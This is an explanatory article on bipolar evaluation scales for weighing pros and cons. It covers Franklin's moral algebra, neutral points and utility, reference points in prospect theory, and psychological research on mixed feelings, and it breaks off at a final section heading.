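# Bipolar evaluation scales for weighing pros and cons

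## What is a bipolar evaluation scale?

A bipolar evaluation scale is a scale for judging options that has a neutral point, with good values on one side and bad values on the other. A hotel guest who rates the breakfast +2 and the street noise −3 is using one. A guest who gives the breakfast three stars out of five probably is not, because three stars are better than two but no point on the scale is defined as the boundary between bad and good. Decision theorists, psychologists and computer scientists study bipolar scales because people often decide by listing the pros and cons of each option, which involves judging things as good or bad, not just as better or worse than one another.

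The classic description of the method is a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked his advice about a hard decision. Franklin described dividing a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and noting the motives on each side as they occurred to him over three or four days. He then estimated their weights. If a pro and a con seemed equal, he struck out both. If one pro seemed equal to two cons, he struck out all three, and he continued until he saw where the balance lay. He called this moral algebra, though he admitted that reasons lack the precision of algebraic quantities. In *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008) take the same view of the decisions they study, in which people can usually sort their reasons into rough levels of importance but can seldom put a figure on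 any of them.

Franklin's method of striking out pros and cons that cancel each other assumes that their strengths lie on the same scale. Someone who could rank the pros among themselves and the cons among themselves, but could not compare a pro with a con, could fill in both columns and never strike out a line.

### Luc's two holidays

Franklin's sheet concerns one course of action, which he might take or leave. With two options there are two sheets to compare. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, give the example of Luc, who is choosing between two holiday destinations and has made this list:

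| | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | scenic landscape (strong) | very high price (strong); airline with a terrible reputation (strong) |
| Option b | tennis court (weak); swimming pool (weak); disco (weak) | undemocratic government (strong) |

Luc can say that the landscape, price, airline and government matter about equally. He can also say that the tennis court, pool and disco matter about equally, and less than the other four, but he cannot say how much less.

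Luc's choice would be easy if one destination had every pro of the other and no extra cons, but his two lists have nothing in common. Franklin's method does not help much either. For option a, the landscape might cancel the airline, leaving the price. For option b, Luc would have to judge whether a pool, a tennis court and a disco together weigh as much as an undemocratic government, and he has no figures for that. Theorists have proposed rules for such cases, but these give different recommendations.

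Bonnefon and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Luc's holiday decision, in which Emma is choosing between two films. The first is by her favourite director, but the cinema shows it dubbed, which she hates, and it had savage reviews. The second is a comedy with an actress she likes, based on a book she enjoyed, but it is playing only at a remote cinema that she would need a taxi to reach. If all that matters about a reason is which side it is on and how strong it is, anyone who knows what Luc should do also knows what Emma should do.

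In this literature, an *argument* is a feature of an option that counts for it (a pro) or against it (a con). The *polarity* of an argument is the side it is on, and its *strength* is how much it matters. The two vary independently. For example, the landscape and the price have opposite polarity but equal strength, while the landscape and the pool have the same polarity but different strengths. The *neutral level* is the point that the person choosing feels is neither good nor bad, and theorists usually write it as 0.

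Dubois and colleagues use the coarsest possible bipolar scale, which has only three values: −, 0 and +. Each feature counts against an option, is irrelevant to it or counts in its favour, and a separate scale records strength. Absent features always count as 0. For example, option a has no pool, and Luc does not count that against it. A traveller who thinks the lack of a pool ruins a holiday would have to list "no pool" as a separate con. A feature with a good side and a bad side (their example is eating chocolate) is listed as both a pro and a con.

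### Preference orders and measurement scales

Luc makes his list to arrive at a preference, which is a different kind of judgement from the entries on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference compares one thing with another, whereas calling something "good" evaluates it on its own.

The usual starting point is the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. A person strictly prefers a to b if a ≽ b holds and b ≽ a does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. The relation is *complete* if, for any two options a and b, a ≽ b or b ≽ a (or both). It is *transitive* if a ≽ c whenever a ≽ b and b ≽ c. A relation with both properties is a *weak order*, which ranks all the options from worst to best, with ties allowed.

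Real preferences can lack either property. When completeness fails, two options are *incomparable*, which is different from being tied. To distinguish the two in an experiment, Bonnefon and colleagues let participants say either that they would agree to choose at random, or that they were unable to decide and would not agree to a random choice. An indifferent person accepts a coin toss, but someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia) would probably refuse it.

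Transitivity can fail when small differences add up. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but may clearly prefer the first to the thousandth. Indifference is then not transitive, although strict preference still can be. The weaker condition that only strict preference must be transitive is called *quasi-transitivity*, and some rules for weighing pros and cons satisfy it but not full transitivity.

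Theorists often put numbers on a preference order, giving the higher number to the better option. What else the numbers mean depends on the type of scale. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how one can change the numbers without losing information. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order carries information, so one may change the numbers in any way that preserves it. On an *interval* scale, of which temperature in Celsius is the standard example, one may multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, which preserves comparisons between differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The conversion does not preserve ratios or the zero point, since 68 is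 not twice 50 and 0 degrees Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as temperature in kelvins, allows only multiplication by a positive constant, which preserves both.

Decision theorists ordinarily measure utility on an interval scale, whose zero is conventional, like that of the Celsius scale. A bipolar scale has a neutral level between good and bad. The fixed zero of a ratio scale need not be neutral in this way. Zero kelvin, for example, is the bottom of its scale and does not divide good temperatures from bad ones. Some ratio scales do have negative values, as Rast (2024) points out in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?* with the example of wealth, which drops below zero when a person is in debt. A scale can also have a neutral level without being a ratio scale. Luc's three values −, 0 and + are ordered but carry no information about distances, and 0 is still neutral.

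### One pole, two poles or two axes

Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot (2008), in *Bipolar and bivariate models in multi-criteria decision analysis*, classify scales by whether they have one pole or two, which they note standard measurement theory does not do. They explain the classification with a buyer judging cars by top speed.

The buyer may think that a faster car is always better. This buyer is using a *unipolar* scale, which runs from less to more and has no point that separates good speeds from bad ones. Or the buyer may have a reference speed in mind, say 150 km/h. A car that does 170 km/h then gets a positive score, one that does 130 gets a negative score, and one that does exactly 150 is at the neutral level. This is a *bipolar* scale, a single axis on which each car has one signed value.

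A third buyer has two reference speeds: 120 km/h, which is undesirably slow, and 180 km/h, which a car ought to reach. A car with a top speed of 150 km/h is good to the extent that it exceeds 120 and bad to the extent that it falls short of 180. If the buyer cannot combine these into one judgement, the car needs two scores, one for how good its speed is and one for how bad. Grabisch and colleagues call this a *bivariate* scale. It has two separate axes, each starting from 0, and the neutral level is the point where they meet.

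The 150 km/h car is thus neutral for the second buyer, who has no feeling about its speed either way, and both good and bad for the third, who has conflicting feelings about it. A single score of 0 would hide this conflict. Psychologists have offered evidence that people can feel both ways at once. The third buyer must still decide whether to buy the car, and to do so has to merge the two scores into a single signed value, the *net evaluation*.

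The overall assessment of an option can take the same three forms. Suppose a buyer scores cars on speed, price and fuel consumption. The overall assessment of each car may be a number that only ranks it against the others. It may be a signed number, which allows the buyer to rate every car as bad. Or it may be a pair of totals, one for everything in the car's favour and one for everything against it.

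Not every comparison has a neutral level. Grabisch and colleagues define the neutral level in terms of *affect*, the psychologists' term for how good or bad something feels. When a person ranks a set of objects by preference, the neutral level is an object in the set such that the person regards everything ranked above it as good and everything ranked below it as bad. A comparison therefore has a neutral level when it runs between two opposite feelings. "More attractive than" has one, because the opposite of attraction is repulsion, and so does "better than", which runs between good and bad. "More permitted than" has an upper limit, since nothing can be more than completely permitted, but it has no neutral level because there is no point where the feeling changes between good and bad.

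The claim is only that relations such as "permitted" lack a neutral level of affect. "Permitted" does have an opposite in "forbidden", but the definition concerns feelings, and permission is not a feeling. Grabisch and colleagues allow that such relations may have a neutral point in another sense, for example in logic.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, add further unipolar cases, including the credibility of an event and the importance of a task. An event's credibility cannot fall below zero. Luc uses importance to grade the strength of his arguments. His list combines a unipolar scale of strength, which starts at "does not matter", with a sign that shows whether each argument is for or against.

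Some scales have a neutral point at one end. Dubois and colleagues describe methods that treat a decision as a set of constraints and grade each option by how badly it violates them. The bottom grade means the violation is unacceptable, and the top grade means there is no violation. No option can be graded better than unobjectionable, so the scale can represent cons but not pros.

Besides the single axis and the pair of axes, *An introduction to bipolar representations of information and preference* lists an asymmetric form of bipolarity, in which positive and negative judgements play different roles. Dubois and colleagues discuss one such method, in which a person first uses constraints to select the most tolerable options and then uses wishes only to choose among them. No pro, however strong, can then make up for a con. If Luc treated an affordable price as a constraint, and option b met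 it, he would drop option a before considering the landscape. Franklin's way of weighing pros against cons requires that either side be able to win.

### Where the subject grew up

Decision theory took the idea of a neutral point from the psychology of attitudes. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues represented evaluation on a single axis from bad through neutral to good. John Cacioppo and others later proposed the two-axis model, arguing that a person can feel drawn to a thing and put off by it at the same time.

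Multicriteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when they have several objectives, adopted the idea late. Grabisch and Labreuche recall that in the mid-1990s, researchers working with one important family of its methods still mostly treated scores as non-negative numbers, with 0 as the worst score. The psychological studies gave them a reason to move zero to the middle of the scale, and they then had to check whether their formulas still made sense for negative scores. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already published cumulative prospect theory in 1992, a numerical theory of choice under risk that evaluates gains and losses separately and then takes the difference.

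Cases like Luc's, where there are no numbers to subtract, belong to qualitative decision theory, which developed within artificial intelligence in the 1990s, partly for practical reasons. The designer of a recommender system, for instance, gains little by asking users for very precise ratings and may have to work with rough ones. Dubois and colleagues complain that this research concentrated on preference orders and somewhat neglected the fact that an option can be good or bad in itself. The first formal rules for ranking options by their pros and cons came mostly from the same field. When Bonnefon and colleagues set out to compare eight such rules with the choices of 62 volunteers, they found very little earlier psychological work to build on.

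## Why might an ordinary utility scale not be enough?

Decision theorists usually measure how much people value their options by utility. If Luc did the same, he would give each holiday a number, with the higher number going to the one he prefers, and would not need a neutral level. Dubois and colleagues object that he could then tell which holiday is better but not whether either is good, because the zero of a utility scale is only conventional.

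The problem appears when a formula turns the rough strengths of Luc's arguments into weights. Luc has seven arguments, so the formula gives each weak argument a weight of 7² = 49 and each strong one a weight of 7³ = 343. Even six weak arguments together weigh only 294, less than a single strong one. Option a has one strong pro and two strong cons, for a total of −343. Option b has three weak pros and one strong con, for a total of −196. Luc therefore prefers b, but both totals are negative, so by this reckoning he would be better off with neither holiday.

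Because utility has an interval scale, one may apply a *positive affine transformation*, replacing a utility function u with cu + d, where c is any positive number and d is any number. Adding 500 to Luc's totals gives 157 and 304. Option b is still ahead by 147, and Luc's choices between gambles would stay the same because the expected utility of every gamble also rises by 500. But both totals are now positive. Since both pairs represent his preferences equally well, the minus signs in the first pair carried no information about those preferences.

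The lost information could affect what Luc does. Dubois and colleagues point out that the best available option may still harm a person, and the worst may still be welcome. Someone choosing between two painful treatments can have a ranking of the same form as someone choosing between two prizes. Knowing that both holidays are bad gives Luc a reason to look for a third or stay at home, but knowing only that b is better than a does not.

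The signs of individual pros and cons are even less secure. In the standard additive model, a buyer scores each car on each attribute and adds up the scores. Grabisch and colleagues cite a theorem for cases where at least three attributes matter and the buyer's preferences meet certain conditions. Under this theorem, the theorist can multiply all the scores by the same positive number and then add a different constant for each attribute. Suppose a car scores −20 for speed and +30 for price, along with some score for fuel consumption. If the theorist adds 100 to every car's speed score and subtracts 100 from every car's price score, this car scores +80 for speed and −70 for price. The totals and the ranking stay the same, but the car's speed now appears to be a pro and its price a con.

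Theories that assign values to sets often assume that adding an item never makes a set worse (if A ⊆ B, then B ≽ A). This is reasonable for a list of pros, but adding "frequent strikes" to the arguments about Luc's airline makes option a worse. Dubois and colleagues therefore replace the assumption with two conditions. If Luc finds option a at least as good as option b, he must still do so after a gains pros or b loses them, and after a loses cons or b gains them. Applying these conditions requires first sorting the arguments into pros and cons. However, an additive utility can easily account for the strikes by giving them a negative weight.

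They similarly complain that methods that grade only violated constraints cannot rate an option as better than neutral. If two hotels meet all of Luc's constraints and one also has a sea view, both get the top grade. Here too, a utility function could give the hotel with the view a higher number, so the case against ordinary utility rests on its lack of a zero marking the neutral point.

### Can "do nothing" supply the zero?

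A defender of ordinary utility can answer that Luc merely left out the option of staying at home. If he gives every argument a signed weight and values each holiday by the sum of its weights, he is using an ordinary additive utility. Staying at home has no pros or cons, so its total is 0, and adding it to his list gives the scale its zero.

| | Option a | Option b | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
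| Original totals | −343 | −196 | 0 |
| After adding 500 | 157 | 304 | 500 |

Both holidays score below staying at home in both rows, and this remains true under any positive affine transformation. If "bad" means "worse than staying at home", an ordinary utility scale therefore preserves which options are bad.

The formal theory of Dubois and colleagues supports this objection. They define a pro as an argument that, on its own, makes an option better than one with no arguments (the empty option), and a con as one that makes it worse. A pro is at least as strong as a con if an option with just those two arguments is at least as good as the empty option. Luc's judgement that the landscape matters as much as the price then means that a holiday with only those two arguments would be exactly as good as the empty option. Preferences therefore determine both polarity and strength, provided that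 they cover enough options, including the empty one. Dubois and colleagues' claim that preference relations cannot express good and bad is true only of preferences among the options actually on offer.

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, makes the same argument about value in general. He holds that anyone who knew which of every two things was better would know everything about goodness. For example, saying it was good that you remembered the corkscrew means that forgetting it would have been worse. Broome contrasts goodness with width. Calling the Mississippi wide compares it with a typical river, but saying an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower, because width has an absolute zero. He thinks goodness has no absolute zero, only the standards of comparison that the context supplies. Other philosophers doubt the reduction. Gustafsson (2016),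 in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*, replies to Erik Carlson's claim to have defined "good" in terms of "better" without ruling out reasonable theories of value by definition, as earlier attempts did.

The objection holds for sums of signed weights, but it requires a neutral option, and doing nothing is not always neutral. For a patient with a serious illness, doing nothing may be terrible, and a treatment that leaves her in constant pain may be better than doing nothing but still bad. If a summer at home would bore Luc, staying at home has a con, so he has to compare the holidays with an imagined option that has no pros or cons. He can never choose that option, so his choices will not show where he ranks it, and someone has to ask him. Once he has made this judgement, he can evaluate a holiday on its own, which is useful when offers arrive one at a time and he must decide whether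 to keep looking.

Doing nothing is even less useful as a neutral point for an attribute like speed, since having no car is not the same as having a car of neutral speed. When Grabisch and colleagues build a model for a particular person, they ask her for two levels on each criterion, one that she considers neutral and one that would satisfy her. They take the idea of a satisfactory level from Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and information stop searching when they find something good enough. An interval scale has two free constants, so setting the neutral level to 0 and the satisfactory level to 1 fixes all the numbers. Doing this for every criterion also makes the scores comparable across criteria.

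Even when one option is truly neutral, others may be neither good, bad nor neutral. Gustafsson (2023), in *The possibility of undistinguishedness*, assumes that good things are better than neutral ones, that bad things are worse than neutral ones, and that all neutral things are equally good. Suppose one holiday is neutral in both comfort and interest, and these two values have no common measure. Some less comfortable but more interesting holiday will then be incomparable with it, so on Gustafsson's assumptions the second holiday cannot be good, bad or neutral. He calls such things *undistinguished* and thinks they are common. For example, many days are neither good nor bad, yet some of them are slightly better than others, so they cannot all be neutral. A single signed number cannot represent an undistinguished option, because every number is positive, negative or zero.

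The objection also assumes that Luc adds up his weights, but some rules treat pros and cons differently. *A revealed reference point for prospect theory* (Werner and Zank, 2018) shows when this makes the position of the zero matter in choices under risk. Under expected utility, a theorist may set the utility of any outcome to 0 and call everything above it a gain without changing any prediction. The same holds if people distort probabilities in the same way for gains and losses. Prospect theory, however, allows a 10 per cent chance of a gain to have a different weight from a 10 per cent chance of a loss. If the weights do differ and the outcomes include both gains and losses, the utility of the reference point must be 0, and the theorist may multiply utilities by a positive constant but may not add one. Moving the zero would apply the weights for gains to some of the losses, or the reverse,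 which can change which option ranks highest.

Other rules leave some pairs of options incomparable. No single utility function can represent these rules, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is higher.

### Looking for the neutral level in people's choices

Even if people treat good and bad differently, Grabisch and colleagues explain that it is hard to find their neutral level by watching what they choose. From a buyer's choices between cars, a theorist can work out which top speeds the buyer prefers to which others, but this order doesn't show which speed is neutral. The theorist also needs a scale whose order is known in advance, a breakpoint on that scale, and a mirror map that pairs each level above the breakpoint with one below.

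Money meets these requirements easily. Amounts have an order that doesn't depend on anyone's choices, "no change" is an obvious breakpoint, and losing €100 is the mirror image of gaining €100. The theorist can therefore compare the two halves of a person's utility curve. If losses matter more to the person than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion, the halves have different shapes. This suggests that the breakpoint means something to the person. The pairing is less obvious on a scale of labels such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". If one side has more labels than the other, the analyst has to ask the person where the missing mirror images would go.

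The result depends heavily on the mirror map, which pairs each loss with a gain. If losing any amount matters exactly as much to someone as gaining twice that amount, pairing a loss of €100 with a gain of €200 makes the two halves of the curve match, and the asymmetry disappears. But a symmetrical curve does not prove that a scale is unipolar. A person may have a clear sense of where good ends and bad begins and still care equally about equal gains and losses. Her choices then do not reveal the neutral level. An analyst who already knows that level needs to measure only one half of the curve and can reflect it to get the other.

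Werner and Zank propose a test that does not assume the reference point is known and uses gambles with a best, a middle and a worst outcome. Suppose a person is indifferent between gamble P, which has a 10 per cent chance of the best outcome, and gamble Q, which has a 20 per cent chance of it but also a higher chance of the worst. The experimenter raises P's chance of the best outcome to 20 per cent, by lowering the chance of the middle one, and asks how far Q's chance of the best outcome must rise to restore the indifference. If the answer is 35 per cent, the person treats 20 per cent as halfway between 10 and 35 per cent. Someone who follows expected utility would answer 30 per cent, whatever the outcomes were.

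The experimenter then repeats the procedure with other outcomes. According to prospect theory, the midpoint can change only when a gain replaces a loss or a loss replaces a gain, so a change shows where the reference point is. The test works only for people who weight the probabilities of gains and losses differently. It also needs choices with known probabilities, so it could not find the neutral level behind a list like Luc's.

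A zero is much easier to find on a scale of differences, because the difference between an option and itself is always zero. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged. Luc's totals differ by 147 whether they are −343 and −196 or 157 and 304. Grabisch and colleagues describe several methods that compare options attribute by attribute in this way. Under a weighted majority rule, a buyer adds the weights of the attributes on which a hatchback is at least as good as a saloon. If the sum reaches a threshold, say 0.6 out of 1, she accepts that the hatchback is at least as good overall.

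The Electre family of methods adds a veto. If the saloon is much better on even one attribute, such as by costing €10,000 less, the buyer does not accept that the hatchback is at least as good, however many attributes favour the hatchback. This kind of rule has a natural zero and treats large disadvantages differently from large advantages. But its zero only separates what favours the hatchback from what favours the saloon, so one car can be favoured even when both are very bad.

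### Where does the zero come from?

Luc's list assumes he knows what counts as neutral. Theorists have proposed several neutral points, including the status quo and what a person expects, aspires to or can be sure of getting. These can differ even in a simple choice. Suppose one gamble pays €100 or nothing with equal probability, and another pays €75 with probability 0.25 and €25 otherwise. Measured from the status quo, every payment is a gain. If a person's zero is the largest amount she can guarantee herself, it is €25, the least the second gamble can pay, and getting nothing is a loss. If her zero is each gamble's average payment, it is €50 for the first and €37.50 for the second, so even €25 is a loss.

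In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) tried to find out which of these standards people use. They gave 139 students and employees at the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between gambles, some with prizes worth about a week's average salary, and estimated which of six rules each participant followed. The status quo and the guaranteed amount together accounted for over 60 per cent of participants, and expectations for about 20 per cent. The status quo share may include people who used no reference point, because all the prizes were positive. Nobody judging from the status quo therefore faced a loss, and in the researchers' model a person who simply maximised expected utility fits the status quo rule.

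The six rules did not include aspirations or goals. If an aspiration is the zero point, everything short of it counts as bad. Grabisch and colleagues avoid this by giving the satisfactory level a value of 1 and keeping 0 for the neutral level, so an option can be good without being satisfactory.

There are so many candidate reference points that theorists can often find one that fits whatever people did. Werner and Zank see this freedom as one reason prospect theory is hard to falsify. Baillon and colleagues give an example from finance. To explain why shares earn so much more than bonds, theorists have to assume that investors' reference points shift over time. But these shifts weaken the theory's explanation of why investors sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long.

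### Should the choice of zero matter?

Moving the zero can also turn a pro into a con, which is a problem for anyone who wants advice about what to choose. A €1,200 fare is a con for a traveller who expected to pay €1,000 and a pro for one who expected €1,500. Collins's *Reference dependence* gives the example of people who end up with $30,000, either $10,000 more or $10,000 less than they expected. Expected utility theory assigns the same value to both cases, whereas prospect theory treats one as a gain and the other as a loss.

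Many decision theorists hold that a rational choice should not depend on how the options are described. The standard illustration is a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Another group read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, and most of them preferred the gamble. The two versions described the same outcomes and differed only in the zero point, which was everyone dying in the first and everyone surviving in the second.

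Broome's position also implies that the location of the zero matters little. He discusses Thomas Nagel's question of whether it is terrible to die at 82, given that people normally die at about that age. Broome answers that dying at 82 is worse than dying later and better than dying sooner, and that there is no further significant fact about whether it is terrible. In his view, arguing over the right standard can only clarify what someone meant by the question.

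In population ethics, however, Broome himself has to take a position on a neutral level, the quality of life at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The choice of level affects how a large population with modest lives compares with a smaller one with excellent lives. Broome sets it above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. Bykvist (2007) argues that the two levels should coincide, and accepts that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would then be better than a smaller population of very good ones. A neutral level of this kind is consistent with Broome's view of goodness, because it concerns which of two worlds is better.

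Defenders of reference-dependent evaluation reply that people do experience gains and losses. Baillon and colleagues describe the theory of Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the value of an outcome has two parts. One depends on what a person gets and the other on how it compares with what she expected. On this view, the person who expected $40,000 and got $30,000 is worse off than the one who expected $20,000 and got the same amount, because she is disappointed.

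This defence is convincing where the reference point affects how someone's life goes. It does not justify the answers in the disease experiment, because the same number of people live and die however the researchers word the question. Critics can also accept that disappointment is bad, count it as a con and keep using ordinary utility.

Luc can avoid one source of error by judging both holidays from the same neutral level. Baillon and colleagues note that measuring outcomes from a reference point does not violate expected utility as long as the point stays fixed. If he compared option a with the best holiday he ever had and option b with a wet week at home, b might win only because he compared it with something worse.

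## Should the good and the bad in an option be kept apart or merged?

Once Luc has fixed his neutral level, he can say that the landscape at option a is good and the price is bad. He still has to evaluate the holiday as a whole. He could merge the good and the bad into one signed value, or score them separately. He might also decide that some cons are so serious that no pro should offset them.

### One axis from bad to good

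The psychologists Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum described their method of rating things on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad", in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A rater makes only one mark on each scale, so moving it towards "good" also moves it away from "bad".

One argument for a single axis is that behaviour is usually a choice between two opposites. Luc either books a holiday or doesn't. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, defend the two-axis model but accept this point, noting that an animal can approach something or retreat from it, and can react faster if it remembers which is better. They also cite a 1956 study by Jack Brehm, in which people who had chosen between two things came to see more good in the one they chose and more bad in the other. The effect was strongest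 when they had liked both about equally. Mixed attitudes may therefore move towards one end of the axis after a decision.

But a mark in the middle can hide a conflict, as with the 150 km/h car. A hotel guest who hardly noticed the hotel and a guest who loved the food but couldn't sleep might both choose the midpoint of a satisfaction scale. In *Beyond the bipolar*, Souders and Yu (2025) recommend asking customers about satisfaction and dissatisfaction on two separate scales. The first guest would then score low on both and the second high on both. Better windows could win over the second guest but would do little for the first.

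### Two axes and a net evaluation

John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed the best-known two-axis model, the *evaluative space model*, in 1994. In it, one process responds to what is attractive about a thing and another to what is threatening or unpleasant. A person's reaction is a point on a bivariate scale, where low values on both axes mean indifference and high values on both mean ambivalence.

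Cacioppo and colleagues compare this to the muscles of the arm. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it, so the forearm can move only one way at a time. But the brain can tense both muscles at once, which stiffens the arm. An observer who records only movement therefore cannot tell whether a still arm is relaxed or rigid.

On a single axis, positivity can rise only if negativity falls. With two axes, each can rise, fall or stay the same, which makes nine combinations. Cacioppo and colleagues give an example from a study of students who received exam results in class. Those who scored above average felt more positive than at the start of the class but no less negative, while those who scored below average felt more negative but no less positive. When positivity and negativity are both high, a small change in either can change which one outweighs the other, which may explain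 why ambivalent attitudes are unstable.

The model must also explain how a person gets from two scores to a decision. Grabisch and colleagues give Cacioppo and Berntson's formula for the net evaluation, or "net predisposition", of a thing on one criterion:

u(x⁺, x⁻) = w⁺v⁺(x⁺) − w⁻v⁻(x⁻) + v⁺⁻(x⁺, x⁻) + c

Here x⁺ is how good the thing is on that criterion and x⁻ is how bad it is. The functions v⁺ and v⁻ convert these into strengths of feeling. They can be curved, since a tenth piece of chocolate usually adds less pleasure than the first. The weights w⁺ and w⁻ determine how much each feeling counts. The term v⁺⁻ covers any effect that the good and the bad have only in combination, as when guilt spoils the taste of the chocolate, and c is a constant.

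Suppose, for example, that v⁺ and v⁻ leave the inputs unchanged, there is no combined effect, and w⁺ = 1, w⁻ = 1.5 and c = 1. The table shows the net evaluation of something equally good and bad.

| Good and bad inputs | Positive part | Negative part | Constant | Net evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 2 | +2 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 and 6 | +6 | −9 | +1 | −2 |

The first row illustrates the *positivity offset*, a weak tendency to approach things that a person has almost no reason to like or dislike. Cacioppo and colleagues suggest that it evolved because an animal without it would never explore and so would miss new sources of food. They cite experiments by Wendi Gardner, one of those colleagues, in which people formed mildly positive impressions of strangers they knew only neutral facts about. People also formed mildly positive impressions of unfamiliar fish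 and insects, so the effect was not just politeness.

The last row illustrates the *negativity bias*, the tendency of negative feelings to grow faster than positive ones as the inputs get stronger. Cacioppo and colleagues also explain this bias in evolutionary terms, since an animal can often recover from a missed meal but not from a fatal attack. They count loss aversion as an example of the bias. Grabisch and colleagues report that in psychological experiments the net evaluation is negative when both feelings are at their maximum.

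To test for both effects, Tiffany Ito, Cacioppo and Peter Lang asked people to rate 472 pictures for how positive, how negative and how arousing they were. They plotted the positive and negative ratings against arousal, which they used as a measure of how strong each picture was. The line for pleasant pictures started higher, as the positivity offset predicts, and the line for unpleasant pictures was steeper, as the negativity bias predicts. For most pictures, though, positive ratings fell as negative ratings rose, so a single axis would have described them fairly well.

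A rival explanation for the negativity bias in judgements of people is that bad acts are better evidence of character than good ones. One theft is good evidence that someone is dishonest, but one honest act is weak evidence of honesty, because thieves also behave honestly most of the time. This explanation predicts that good performances should count for more than bad ones in judgements of ability, since a weak chess player cannot win a strong tournament but a strong player can have a bad day. Gardner found a negativity bias in judgements of ability as well, which counts against the rival explanation. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015) found that people's negative attitudes spread to new objects more readily than positive ones on average, but they think that a negativity bias appears only under some conditions.

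If bad things weigh more than good things, a pro and a con of equal size do not cancel, and Franklin could strike them out only if his estimates already included the extra weight. The positivity offset makes it harder to use an option with no pros or cons as the neutral point, because that option scores +1 in the table and a person might feel slightly drawn to it.

### Can people feel good and bad at the same time?

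Russell and Carroll argued in 1999 that even a little happiness rules out sadness, and vice versa. The correlation between ratings of the two still need not be close to −1, because many people are neither happy nor sad at a given moment and score low on both. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a single axis, and the test is whether anyone scores above zero on both.

Carroll and Russell also found a problem with the usual questionnaires. They gave people a seven-point scale that ran from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points in between. Every participant gave the lowest of these a negative label such as "sad", and most put neutral near the middle. Designers intended such scales to be unipolar, but people read them as bipolar. Someone who felt nothing in particular might therefore mark the middle of both a happiness scale and a sadness scale, and a researcher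 would wrongly record mixed feelings.

To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked people whether they felt happy at all, and asked how happy only if they said yes. They did the same for sadness. With these questions, only 11 per cent of participants reported feeling both.

Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, asked the same stricter questions on occasions when mixed feelings were more likely. Participants had just watched *Life Is Beautiful*, a tragicomedy set partly in a concentration camp, or were students moving out of their dormitories or graduating from college. In ordinary situations most participants felt either happy or sad but not both, while on these occasions many felt both. The differences were medium to large, between 0.72 and 0.88 standard deviations.

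People who said yes to both questions afterwards could still have felt happy at one moment and sad at the next. In later experiments, Larsen showed people a clip from the same film and had them press one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad. He told TODAY that about half of them pressed both.

By early 2014, researchers had produced mixed feelings in at least 63 experiments with 7,157 participants. They used films, music, pictures, advertisements and personal memories, and the average effect was 0.77 standard deviations. Experimenters who asked directly about mixed feelings tended to find larger effects than those who took the lower of two ratings. Under the second method, a person who rated happiness 4 and sadness 2 would score 2. *A Darkness Shining in Brightness* (Gerhart, 2024) reviews the many measures now in use and notes that their variety makes results hard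 to compare.

These experiments provide good evidence that people report mixed feelings, even when the questions are strict. It is less clear whether the two feelings are present at once or alternate quickly. Cacioppo and colleagues describe how rats that taste a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine switch back and forth between vigorous movements of acceptance and rejection. If the two tastes cancelled, the rats would react mildly. *Bittersweet*, a review of the neuroscience, hypothesizes that people sometimes alternate between the two feelings and sometimes have them together.

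In *Neural patterns associated with mixed valence feelings differ in consistency and predictability*, Vaccaro, Wu and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 people as they watched a bittersweet animated film. They then watched it again outside the scanner and marked when they had felt positive, negative or mixed. According to USC Dornsife, the researchers' college, the mixed periods had their own consistent patterns of brain activity. This kind of scan measures changes in blood flow over several seconds, so it could miss very fast alternation between positive and negative feelings. Cesari's systematic review, *Brain Correlates of Bittersweetness* (2025), reports that theorists still disagree about the question.

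A decision analyst does not need to settle whether a person's overall emotional state can be happy and sad at once. Larsen and colleagues note that even Russell, who denies this, accepts that people can evaluate a thing as both good and bad. Many people, for example, say they feel both good and bad about affirmative action, and those who do also report more tension and indecision. Luc can likewise see a great deal for and against option a without feeling bittersweet about it.

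However, mixed feelings may make people less reliable judges of their own net evaluation. In *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, Vaccaro, Shakthivel and colleagues (2025) tested samples of 140 and 311 people and found that the stronger their mixed feelings, the less certain they were about what they felt. An analyst who asks an ambivalent person for a single number may therefore get a different answer if they ask again an hour later. Two separate scores might be steadier, though the researchers did not test this.

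### Chocolate and broccoli

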